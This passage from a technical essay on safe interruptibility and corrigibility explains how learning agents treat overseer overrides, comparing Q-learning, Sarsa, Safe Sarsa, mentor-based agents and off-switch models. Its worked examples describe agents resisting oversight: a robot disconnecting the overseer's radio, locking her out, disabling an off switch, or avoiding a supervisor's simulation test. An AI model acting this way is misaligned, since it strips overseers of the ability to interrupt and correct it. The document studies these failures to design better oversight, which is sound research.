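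A label can carry more information if the hidden condition lasts. Suppose each morning's weather matches the previous morning's with probability 0.8. If the overseer leaves right after a labelled morning, the next crossing succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, compared with 0.74 if the overseer leaves right after a morning when it let the robot cross. But the robot can infer this only under a hypothesis that links overrides to ice, and it must take the success rate for icy crossings from its prior.

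A label that included a reason, such as "ice", would settle which hypothesis is right, but the robot still wouldn't learn what happens during an icy crossing.

### Agents that learn from a mentor

Some theoretical agents let a mentor choose actions for them, and they show how much of the labelled record a guarantee requires. The agent's own program decides when to hand over control, so the timing of a takeover depends only on the history and independent chance, which rules out one source of confounding.

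In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) introduce Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. They designed it this way because of a theorem about agents that explore enough to become optimal in every computable environment. Unless such an agent can attain nearly maximal reward forever, it eventually either causes any given event, including its own destruction, or loses the ability to cause it.

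For each step, Mentee's history records the executed action, an observation, a reward and a label showing who acted. Mentee uses every step to update its posterior over environments, because the percept is the environment's response to the action regardless of who took it. It uses only the steps labelled as the mentor's to update a separate posterior over her policy. Suppose the mentor crosses the bridge on 10 of her 100 mornings and Mentee crosses on 90 of its 100. With labels and a uniform prior, Mentee estimates her crossing rate at about 0.11. Without labels, the estimate would be 0.5, because Mentee's mornings would be counted as hers.

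Mentee uses its model of the mentor to work out how much it would learn by deferring to her. The probability of deferring is

β = Σ 1/(m²(m+1)) · min{1, (η/m) · V(m, k)}

The sum runs over every possible duration m and every k from 0 to m − 1, as far back as the history goes. V(m, k) is the information that Mentee, k steps ago, expected to gain from m steps of mentoring, and η is a constant that sets how readily it explores. Including recent values of V helps keep the probability from falling before the mentor completes a run of m steps.

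Mentee starts with a prior of finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, its probability of deferring goes to zero and its expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. The theorems assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among those Mentee considers, and that it plans only a limited distance ahead. In a simple test environment with irreversible mistakes, Mentee outperformed its weak mentor. But Cohen and colleagues don't claim that it is safe overall, because it might generalise badly and destroy itself while acting on its own.

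The mentor in these theorems sees only the history. If she can also see the ice, she crosses on dry mornings and takes the road on icy ones, so she succeeds 75% of the time. A robot that can't see the ice succeeds at most 60% of the time on its own, which is the success rate of taking the road, however long it watches her and however the history is labelled.

In Vanessa Kosoy's delegative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't observe rewards. It can choose an action that delegates the step to an advisor, whose own action then appears in the percept. Each hypothesis combines an environment, a reward function and an advisor policy, so it predicts what the advisor does. The advisor's choices are therefore evidence about both the environment and the reward function.

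The strength of this evidence depends on the advisor's rationality. Kosoy assumes that the advisor takes an action that loses value Δ at most e^(−βΔ) times as often as its most frequent action, where β now measures the advisor's rationality. At β = 50, the advisor takes an action that loses a tenth of the maximum value at most 0.7% as often as its most frequent action.

Suppose an agent has three actions. One is a permanent trap, one earns nothing and one earns a reward of 1, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It can delegate for a while, note which action the advisor takes most often, and take that action from then on. Kosoy proves that the agent's expected loss compared with the best policy goes to zero as it plans further ahead. The advisor must also become more rational, with β growing faster than the planning time scale to the power 2/3. The proof requires the advisor to know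 the environment, although a variant needs only well-founded beliefs about it. Cohen and colleagues describe a later version of Kosoy's agent for worlds with finitely many visible states. This version takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there.

The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses neither a label for overridden steps nor a model of the mentor. Its history contains only the executed action, the observation and the reward, and its Bayes mixture covers only environments. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also allows for a large loss of −L. After a long run of high rewards, the agent can therefore lose much more than it can gain by trying something new. A program hands control to a mentor for one step whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, and for longer periods at random times.

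They prove that the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε), for any positive ε, where T is the total number of steps. Their safety result covers events that a short program can recognise in the history, such as the first crossing of a bridge. The agent's own policy does not trigger such an event before a mentor has. The guarantee needs no label because it depends only on whether the event has already happened.

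Supervision fades slowly under the theorem's schedule. At step t, a random handover to a mentor starts with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a handover at step one million lasts about 230 steps and the gap before the next one averages about 100, so mentors are in control about 70% of the time. At step one trillion, they are still in control about 4% of the time.

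A mentor also needs different knowledge from an overseer who blocks dangerous actions. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that a mentor only has to know one safe action, not recognise every catastrophic one. Cohen and colleagues add that a person who would never carry out a complicated and dangerous plan might still fail to see the danger when an agent begins one. They still prefer blocking when the person can recognise risky actions as they arise, because it disturbs a capable agent least.

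### Should an override count as evidence about the goal?

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, treats an override as information about what people want. In its model, a robot is unsure how useful an action would be to a human. It can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. A rational human stops it only if the action would do harm, so an override shows the robot that the action would have been harmful.

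Suppose a robot's crossing is worth 10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Crossing without asking is worth −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Asking is worth 6 on average because the human blocks the harmful crossings. If the human stops the robot, the robot can infer that this crossing was worth −20.

Orseau and Armstrong don't want the agent to treat overrides as evidence of what people want. In their warehouse example, a human carries the robot indoors because it is raining, and the robot should not conclude that anyone objects to its fetching boxes from outside. The reward in their framework already gives the agent its goal, so the agent doesn't need to infer it from overrides. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the agent can't observe the human's reward and has to infer it from behaviour.

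People's mistakes weaken the off-switch argument. If the human makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, an override raises the probability of a harmful crossing from 0.4 to only about 0.73. Real corrections can be even weaker evidence. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three handling tasks. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, judged against a reference for each task. Given a correction, the odds that the person's action was the better one were therefore between about 1.07:1 and 2.3:1. People tended to step in when the robot stalled, so a takeover may be better evidence of slow progress than of a bad action.

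Repeated overrides are also hard to interpret because they may not be independent evidence. Suppose the robot assumes that operators block 90% of attempts on damaged bridges and 10% on good ones. One block multiplies the odds of damage by 9. If the robot treats 50 blocks as independent, it multiplies the odds by 9⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. But an operator who formed a mistaken opinion on the first day will block every attempt for the same reason. If the robot assumes that she decides once and never changes her mind, all 50 blocks together multiply the odds by only 9. The labels are the same in both cases, so the robot's confidence depends almost entirely on its assumptions about the operator.

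Ignoring overrides causes problems when they concern the goal. If an operator stops a robot every time it drives across a flowerbed, a safely interruptible robot still learns that the flowerbed is the fastest route. It will take that route as soon as nobody stops it, so the operator can never stop watching. If she blocks every attempt, her decisions may also be the robot's only evidence of the harm it would do.

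Labels let a designer treat overrides differently depending on the reason for them. The environment model can condition on every label, while a separate model of human preferences predicts only the overrides that the operator marked as objections to the action. A maintenance stop would then not affect what the robot infers about the goal. This depends on operators giving the right reason, which they often have to do in a hurry.

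### Experiments on which action to store

Krasowski and colleagues trained agents on the intended action, the intended action with a penalty for each intervention, the executed action, or both actions. In the last case, each intervention produces one training example with the intended action and the penalty, and another with the executed action.

The table shows results from the quadrotor task when the wrapper replaced unsafe actions with randomly chosen safe ones. Each entry gives the trained agents' average reward over 30 test episodes (closer to zero is better) and the share of steps on which the wrapper still intervened.

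| Algorithm | Intended | Intended with penalty | Executed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.43 (86%) | −0.36 (41%) |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.38 (32%) |
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.18 (7%) | −0.21 (6%) |
| SAC | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.16 (5%) |

Storing the executed action hurt PPO badly but made little difference to TD3 and SAC. PPO assumes that its current policy chose the actions it learns from, and an override breaks this assumption. TD3 and SAC are off-policy, so they can learn from actions that another policy chose. Trained on this data, PPO also kept proposing unsafe actions on more than 80% of steps. The data linked each outcome to the safe replacement, so PPO received no direct signal about its own unsafe proposal.

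The type of wrapper affected the result less. When the wrapper chose the closest safe action instead of a random one, training on executed actions again lowered PPO's reward, from −0.31 to −0.44 with continuous actions. TD3's reward rose slightly, from −0.25 to −0.21. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty where possible, and executed actions only for off-policy methods. They warn that a penalty might lead an agent to exploit the altered reward in other tasks.

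These experiments do not contradict the argument for recording executed actions in a Bayesian agent. The agent's posterior treats actions as given, regardless of who chose them, so it resembles an off-policy method in this respect. PPO has difficulty because of how it improves its policy, and it does not learn a model of the environment.

Learning from intended actions also has a weakness, because different intended actions can lead to the same executed action and reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem, which it calls action aliasing, in wrappers that execute the safe action closest to the intended one. Suppose such a wrapper limits a vehicle to 30 km/h. Intended speeds of 40 and 90 km/h both become 30 and earn the same reward, so an agent that learns from its intentions has no reason to prefer 40. If the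 wrapper has both the intended and executed actions, a common remedy is to add a penalty proportional to the difference between them, which is 10 km/h for an intended speed of 40 and 60 km/h for an intended speed of 90.

Markgraf and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable value is the same whether the designer treats the wrapper as part of the environment or the policy. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the wrapper was part of the policy, but with suitable corrections this version matched or outperformed the other in a range of tasks. The choice therefore matters more for how easily an algorithm learns than for what it can eventually achieve.

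### Robot intervention logs in 2026

Robotics projects now often record both the action the policy proposed and the one the robot executed. *I3L* (2026), which trains mobile robots to handle objects, logs both along with camera images, the state of the robot's body and an intervention label. The label distinguishes human demonstrations, takeovers, autonomous operation and the 15 frames just before a takeover. Those frames are labelled separately because the robot was still in control, but its behaviour may have prompted the operator to step in.

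If a policy stops running during a takeover, there are no intended actions to record. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the policy keeps making predictions on a fixed schedule while a person drives, and training pairs each rejected prediction with the action taken instead. Both the start and the end of an override provide evidence. The operator can see the latest prediction, and if she hands back control after inspecting it, the log marks it as accepted and training does not count it as a mistake.

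*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, recommends labelling separately whether the recording is intact, how the task turned out, and who was in control. It also recommends marking the periods before, during and after an intervention. A frozen camera and a dropped cup can both end in a failed attempt, but only the dropped cup shows something about the robot's abilities. With a single "failed" flag, engineers would either train on corrupted data or throw away real failures.

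Some logs that suit imitation would bias an environment model. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which trained policies across 96 robots, marks every frame to show whether a person or the policy supplied the action. The policy learns to imitate only stretches in which a person supplied every action, which leaves out the hesitation and jerky movements around a handover. But the part of the system that learns from takeovers stores only successful trajectories. That makes sense for imitation, but an environment model trained on the same data would overestimate the chance of success because the failures are missing.

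A yes-or-no label fails when a person only nudges the robot. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) models such a correction as a blend of two actions:

a = (1 − α) · a_robot + α · a_human

With a correction strength α of 0.3, the recorded action is 70% the robot's and 30% the person's. Suppose the robot chooses to steer 10 degrees left, the person wants 10 degrees right, and the vehicle turns 4 degrees left. If the log contains only the executed action and a label, an engineer might conclude that the person wanted to go left. If it also contains the robot's action and α, the engineer can calculate that the person wanted 10 degrees right.

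For each correction, the paper's log also stores who made it and when, a copy of the policy before the update, the random seed, and the number of training steps. Engineers can replay the updates in order and reproduce the deployed policy exactly, which helps them trace a mistake to one overseer. Otherwise, that overseer's corrections would also affect what later users see the robot do, and therefore what they correct.

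Who writes the log matters too. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) puts human override and auditing in a layer outside the agent, so that engineers can inspect and change the rules without touching the agent's model. In 1,000 randomised simulation trials, this layer intercepted about 96% of unauthorised actions. An unlabelled step in such a system's log shows that nobody intervened, but the action may still have been among the roughly 4% of unauthorised actions that the layer missed.

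## Does an agent that can predict the overseer act on the prediction?

A robot that has learned the override rule doesn't have to use it when it plans. Suppose a ferry runs beside the bridge and succeeds on 70% of mornings. The overseer still sends the robot by road on 60% of its bridge attempts but never interferes with the ferry, and the robot knows all these rates. If it plans as though every attempt will go through, it compares success rates of 0.9 for the bridge and 0.7 for the ferry, and chooses the bridge. If it allows for the overseer, the rate for attempting the bridge drops to 0.54, and it takes the ferry. The robot has the same model in both cases but a different planner, which is the part of the agent that uses the model to compare courses of action.

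Over 50 supervised mornings, taking the ferry yields 35 successful deliveries and attempting the bridge yields 27. A designer might still want the robot to attempt the bridge, because a robot that expects overrides to reduce its deliveries has a reason to prevent them. Suppose it can spend the first morning disconnecting the overseer's radio. It then expects 49 × 0.9 = 44.1 deliveries by bridge, more than the ferry's 35, so it disconnects the radio. A robot that plans as if there will be no overrides expects 50 × 0.9 = 45 deliveries without spending a morning on the radio, so it leaves the radio alone.

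### What safe interruptibility requires

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* notes that a designer can make any policy interruptible by applying the interruption operator to it. Safe interruptibility concerns what the agent learns while it is subject to interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong require that, for every initiation function and interruption policy, some schedule with θₜ rising to 1 lets the base policy become asymptotically optimal, in the strong or the weak sense described earlier.

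A policy that is already optimal for the true environment passes immediately, so a designer could finish training before connecting the switch. The difficulty arises when the agent keeps learning while people interrupt it.

Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state example to show that an agent can fail the test even with a perfect model. In state s₁, action a earns 1 and leads to state s₂, while action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent in s₁. In s₂, action a earns 1, but with probability θ the overseer forces action b, which earns 0. The discount factor is 0.5, so each reward counts half as much as it would one step earlier.

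Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and always choosing b in s₁ is worth 1.8. With interruptions, always choosing a is worth less than

1 + 0.5 · (1 − θ) + 0.5 = 2 − θ/2

The last 0.5 comes from the generous assumption that every step after the second earns 1. At θ = 0.5 the bound is 1.75, and it falls as θ rises. A planner that accounts for interruptions therefore takes 1.8 and never enters s₂. Nobody interrupts it, so its history looks like that of an agent with no overseer. But at every step its policy is worth 0.2 less than the best policy would be worth without interruptions, so it fails even the weak version of the definition.

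### Q-learning, Sarsa and Safe Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of each action in each state. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning uses r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the highest estimate for any action in s′.
- Sarsa uses r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action executed next.

In the two-state example, the correct values in s₂ without interruptions are 2 for action a and 1 for action b. When the agent moves from s₁ to s₂, Q-learning's target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, whether or not the overseer then forces action b. Sarsa's target is 2 if the agent keeps control and 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 if the overseer forces b. At θ = 0.5 the average target is 1.75, and it drops further as the estimates for s₂ fall. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in s₁.

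Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in a finite environment where every state can be reached from every other, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. They prove that Sarsa is not, but a small change makes it safely interruptible. The modified version, Safe Sarsa, draws the next action a′ from the base policy and uses its value in the target, even when the overseer has executed a different action. As the base policy explores less, the target approaches Q-learning's.

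*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes an older idea that leads to the same repair. It uses corrective rewards, which compensate an agent for the value it loses when its policy changes. Q-learning needs no correction. For Sarsa, the correction is the discounted value of the action the base policy would have taken minus that of the action executed. After an override in s₂, this is 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5, which raises the target from 1.5 to 2.

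The difference also appeared when Leike and colleagues trained two neural-network agents in their off-switch environment for a million steps each. Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, while A2C, which learns from its current policy's own behaviour, used the button to disable them. However, Rainbow ignored the interruptions only after a small change to its code, which made it learn from "up", the action actually taken, when the interruption mechanism replaced "left" with "up".

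### Three learning objectives

Leike and colleagues, like Orseau and Armstrong, linked the difference to whether an algorithm is off-policy, like Q-learning, or on-policy, meaning that it learns about the policy it is following. Langlois and Everitt show that this is not the deciding factor. They define a modified-action Markov decision process, in which a function P_A(a | π, s) gives the probability that action a takes effect in state s when the agent's policy is π. P_A can describe a safety filter, a damaged motor or a supervisor who inspects a neural network's activations before letting it act.

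They compare three objectives that lead to the same policy when nothing modifies the actions:

- Reward maximisation selects the policy that earns the most in total, with all modifications included.
- Bellman optimality, which Q-learning uses, values an action by its reward plus the value of the best action in the next state.
- Policy value, which Sarsa uses, values an action by its reward plus the value of the action that comes next.

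The last objective is ambiguous when an overseer can intervene, because "the action that comes next" can mean the action the agent's policy selects or the action executed. If it means the selected action, the learning rule is the same as Safe Sarsa's. Langlois and Everitt prove that this rule, like Q-learning, leads to the optimal policy for a world without modifications. The rule is still on-policy, because it learns the value of the agent's current policy.

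One result from Leike and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. Their version of Rainbow learned from targets that used one step of actual reward and its own estimates after that, and it drank in the whisky task. With three steps of actual rewards in the targets, it quickly learned not to drink, because those rewards reflected the random actions that follow a drink.

If the policy-value objective uses executed actions, it may have no solution. In Langlois and Everitt's counterexample, action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent choose again. The overseer replaces action 3 with action 2 only if the policy always chooses action 3. If the policy chooses action 3 with probability below 1, action 3 has the highest value, so the agent should always choose it. But if it always does, the overrides reduce the value of action 3 to −0.8, which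 is lower than the value of action 1, so no policy is consistent with its own action values.

Ordinary Sarsa also fails to account for the override it is about to trigger, though it accounts for overrides at later steps. Langlois and Everitt show this with a choice between three actions that earn 1, 0 and −1, where the overseer tends to execute whichever actions the policy makes least likely. Q-learning, Sarsa and Safe Sarsa all learned to choose the best action every time, but the overseer let that action through only about 2% of the time, and the algorithms' average reward was −0.46.

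### The oversight test

In Langlois and Everitt's experiment with a supervisor who simulates the agent first, the agent can choose to do the simulated task instead of the real one. In the simulated task, it earns 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting the flawed reward. In the real task, it earns 2 and 3 for the same outcomes. An abort earns −3. 10% of the time, the environment sends the agent to the task it did not choose, so that it experiences both.

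They trained each algorithm 100 times for 10 million steps, and every run of the same algorithm ended with the same policy. The last column shows the average reward those policies earn under supervision, counting the 10% of choices that are switched.

| Policy | Chooses | In either task | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended by the designer | real | completes | 1.8 |
| Learned by Q-learning and Safe Sarsa | real | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
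| Learned by Sarsa | simulated | tries to exploit | 0.6 |

All three algorithms began with the intended policy because of how they broke ties, and then learned to do worse. Q-learning values the real exploit at 3, as if there were no supervisor. Sarsa does the same once it is in the real task. But it values entering the real task by the action executed there, the abort, so it stays in the simulation.

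The evolutionary algorithm, evolution strategies, took overrides into account in this test and the next two. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Safe Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because agents that keep getting caught make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

### The off switch and the whisky

The other two tests use the off-switch and whisky environments from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In the whisky task, the agent walks towards gold that gives a reward of 50 and can drink whisky on the way for a reward of 5. After it drinks, a random move replaces its chosen move 90% of the time, which tends to take it away from the gold. Langlois and Everitt shrank the grid to four cells by two. The main text reports 15 runs of 100 million steps for each algorithm, but an appendix gives 10 runs of 10 million.

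Safe Sarsa made the same choices as Q-learning, leaving the off switch alone but drinking the whisky. Sarsa avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. Safe Sarsa's results were less stable in the off-switch task, where individual runs switched between strategies late in training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed learning rate they used there.

Q-learning values each action as if nothing will modify the agent's later actions, whether a supervisor who stops it or a drink that makes it stagger. This assumption leads the agent to drink the whisky, since it gains five points and the algorithm values the next steps as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold. The same assumption produces the good result with the off switch. The agent has no reason to take a detour to the button, because Q-learning values the corridor as if the agent could always walk through.

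### Planning with a Bayesian model

A Bayesian agent can separate the two cases because it has an explicit model, and the planner can use the override rule or leave it out. If the agent plans with its base policy in a model of executed actions, the value of a history h is

V(h) = max over a of Σ ξ(e | h a) · [ r + γ · V(h a e) ]

The override rule f does not appear here, so the agent can know it perfectly without any effect on its choices. To plan for the overseen environment, it adds an average over what the wrapper might execute:

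V_f(h) = max over a of Σ f(a′ | a, h) · ξ(e | h a′) · [ r + γ · V_f(h a′ e) ]

AIXI's usual definition has the first form because it assumes that AIXI will choose every future action itself. But if its history contains intended actions, the mixture already includes the overseer's influence, and the same formula produces the second kind of plan. A designer who wants both options needs a record that lets the agent learn the world and the override rule separately.

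Self-AIXI falls between the two. It plans one step ahead and relies on predictions of its own behaviour for later steps. If it learns those predictions from executed actions, they include future overrides, so it should avoid s₂ for the same reason Sarsa does.

| What the planner assumes | Override at this step | Overrides at later steps | Similar learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will control every action | ignored | ignored | Q-learning, Safe Sarsa |
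| It will behave as its executed actions predict | ignored | counted | Sarsa |
| The override rule applies throughout | counted | counted | direct reward maximisation |

In the three-action task, a planner of the last type would deliberately choose the worst action. The overseer would then execute each of the other two actions about 49% of the time, for an average reward of 0.46.

A designer can also split f into an overseer part and a damage part, and have the planner use only the damage part. The robot would then avoid whisky, or a room where radiation scrambles its memory, without trying to avoid its operator. This requires labels that reliably distinguish the two causes. If the log records a motor fault as an operator's override, the planner will ignore the fault.

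For overrides that the planner does count, f should also specify how long they last. Conrad and colleagues extend Orseau and Armstrong's scheme with a termination function, which gives the probability that the supervisor hands back control after a certain number of steps. If this probability is always 0.2, an override lasts five steps on average. They also set θ = 1, so that an override never fails once the drone is in use.

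### Acting as if overrides were impossible

*‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* describes effective disbelief, another way to make an agent ignore something it knows. The designer fixes the agent's reward at a constant value whenever the unwanted event occurs. The agent's actions then can't affect its reward in those cases, so it plans for the others. In the paper's example, a robot gives out wristbands at a concert to guests who are old enough to drink, and a person checks the ID of 1% of guests. If the robot's reward depends only on the guests who are checked, it behaves as if a person will check everyone.

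The proof requires that the agent's actions cannot change the probability of the event, which is often untrue of overrides. A robot that earns nothing on overridden mornings would have a strong reason to disconnect the overseer's radio, because more of its deliveries would then count.

An agent with effective disbelief can also choose differently from a planner that leaves out f. In the ice example, the weather doesn't depend on the robot's actions, so the proof applies to the event "the bridge is icy". A robot that disbelieves in this event plans only for dry mornings, so it expects a success rate of 0.9 on the bridge and prefers it to the road's 0.6. A planner that keeps the full model but removes the overseer still averages over the weather, so it expects 0.5 on the bridge and takes the road. If the overseer might leave, only the second calculation gives the right answer.

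### When the agent can see the overseer coming

So far, the robot has experienced an override only as a change in its own actions. Suppose its camera also shows the operator walking to her panel before she presses the button. Her walk is part of the percept, so the robot learns to predict it whichever actions the wrapper records. A planner that assumes it controls its own actions still accounts for the rest of her behaviour. If she locks a gate or lifts the robot off the bridge, she has not replaced any of its actions, and the robot has an ordinary reason to avoid her.

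The robot might resist the button even if pressing it only replaces the robot's actions. Suppose a lamp lights when the operator presses the button, which she does on 60% of bridge mornings, and the override always works. The robot has therefore never got onto the bridge with the lamp lit. Suppose it gives 0.5 weight to the hypothesis that crossings with the lamp lit always fail. Leaving the ferry aside, it expects a success rate of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.63 from a bridge morning, compared with 0.9 if it could keep her from the panel. This gives it a reason to lock her out, even though it plans as if it will choose its own route after the press. One successful crossing with the lamp lit would refute the hypothesis, but that requires the override to fail at least once.

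Advance knowledge can also undermine a simple test for safe interruptibility. Leike and colleagues score an agent in the off-switch environment by its reward in episodes without an interruption. They warn in a footnote that this approximation can fail if the agent knows beforehand whether it will be interrupted. Such an agent could behave differently in the interrupted episodes, which the score leaves out. They add that using the score as the training objective could introduce a bias. The agent might, for instance, seek an interruption whenever an episode was going badly.

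An agent should sometimes act on its prediction that it will be interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong want it to prepare for scheduled interruptions, such as one that lasts an hour every night from 2am, without resisting them. For example, the robot should not start across the bridge with a parcel at 1:59. A planner that ignores interruptions won't prepare for them, but one that takes them into account may also look for a way to cancel them. Orseau and Armstrong think scheduled interruptions may require a completely different solution.

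Yudkowsky objects in *Interruptibility* that the approach changes only what happens after an actual interruption, so it does not help with an AI that foresees one. This objection is too strong for agents that plan with a model, such as Orseau and Armstrong's universal agent, which is safely interruptible because it plans as if it will keep control. The objection does apply when the agent can see and obstruct the operator.

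Yudkowsky also argues that an advanced agent that knew about the code that makes it interruptible would have no reason to want to keep it. The formula for V supports this argument, because an agent that expects no further overrides also expects no loss from removing the override mechanism. Any small advantage could then be reason enough to remove it. If disconnecting the radio made the robot lighter and raised its success rate on the bridge from 0.9 to 0.92, the robot would expect 49 × 0.92 = 45.08 deliveries instead of 45, and would disconnect the radio.

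### Other kinds of agent, and a reward for keeping the switch

While his paper with Orseau was under review, Armstrong published *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents* (2016), which tabulates what different learning agents need to accept changes. A corrigible agent neither seeks nor avoids changes to its values, while interruptibility concerns changes to its policy. The table also includes μ-interruptibility, a weaker property that applies only after the agent has learned enough to identify the true environment or its best policy. That condition leaves aside the problem of exploration, which disqualifies AIXI from the full definition.

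The remedies in the table include compensatory rewards, modified algorithms, retraining, and interruption probabilities that rise very slowly. Armstrong concludes that no single method matters most, and that finding one that suits a particular agent is generally not too hard. Orseau and Armstrong, however, left open whether algorithms that search directly for a good policy could easily be made safely interruptible.

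In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) instead lets the agent predict its overseer but gives it a reason to keep the switch working. He first argues that no agent that maximises a single reward signal can meet all the usual requirements for accepting correction in every environment. He uses environments where the agent can either shut down and earn 0 from then on, or tamper with its reward and receive more than twice the normal maximum at every step. An agent that maximises this signal earns more by tampering and staying switched on.

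Nayebi therefore gives the agent five separate objectives, with weights that make the safety objectives take priority over the task. They cover deferring to the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding actions with a large impact, and doing the task. The switch objective penalises any change in the predicted probability that the switch works:

U₂ = − | P(switch works now) − P(switch works after the action) |

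In the ferry example, disconnecting the radio lowers this probability from 1 to 0. Even a planner that counts overrides would gain only 44.1 − 35 = 9.1 deliveries by disconnecting it, so a penalty worth more than that would stop it. The robot would still take the ferry to avoid overrides, so it would fail Orseau and Armstrong's definition even though it leaves the overseer's controls alone.

Nayebi proves that an agent with these objectives defers to the human in a single-round game where it can act, wait for approval or switch itself off. For longer tasks and imperfectly learned objectives, he proves only a bound on the probability of a violation. He counts a switch as working if the agent would shut down once the human gave the order, so a robot that locked the operator out of the control room would still have a working switch. One of the other objectives would have to prevent the lockout.
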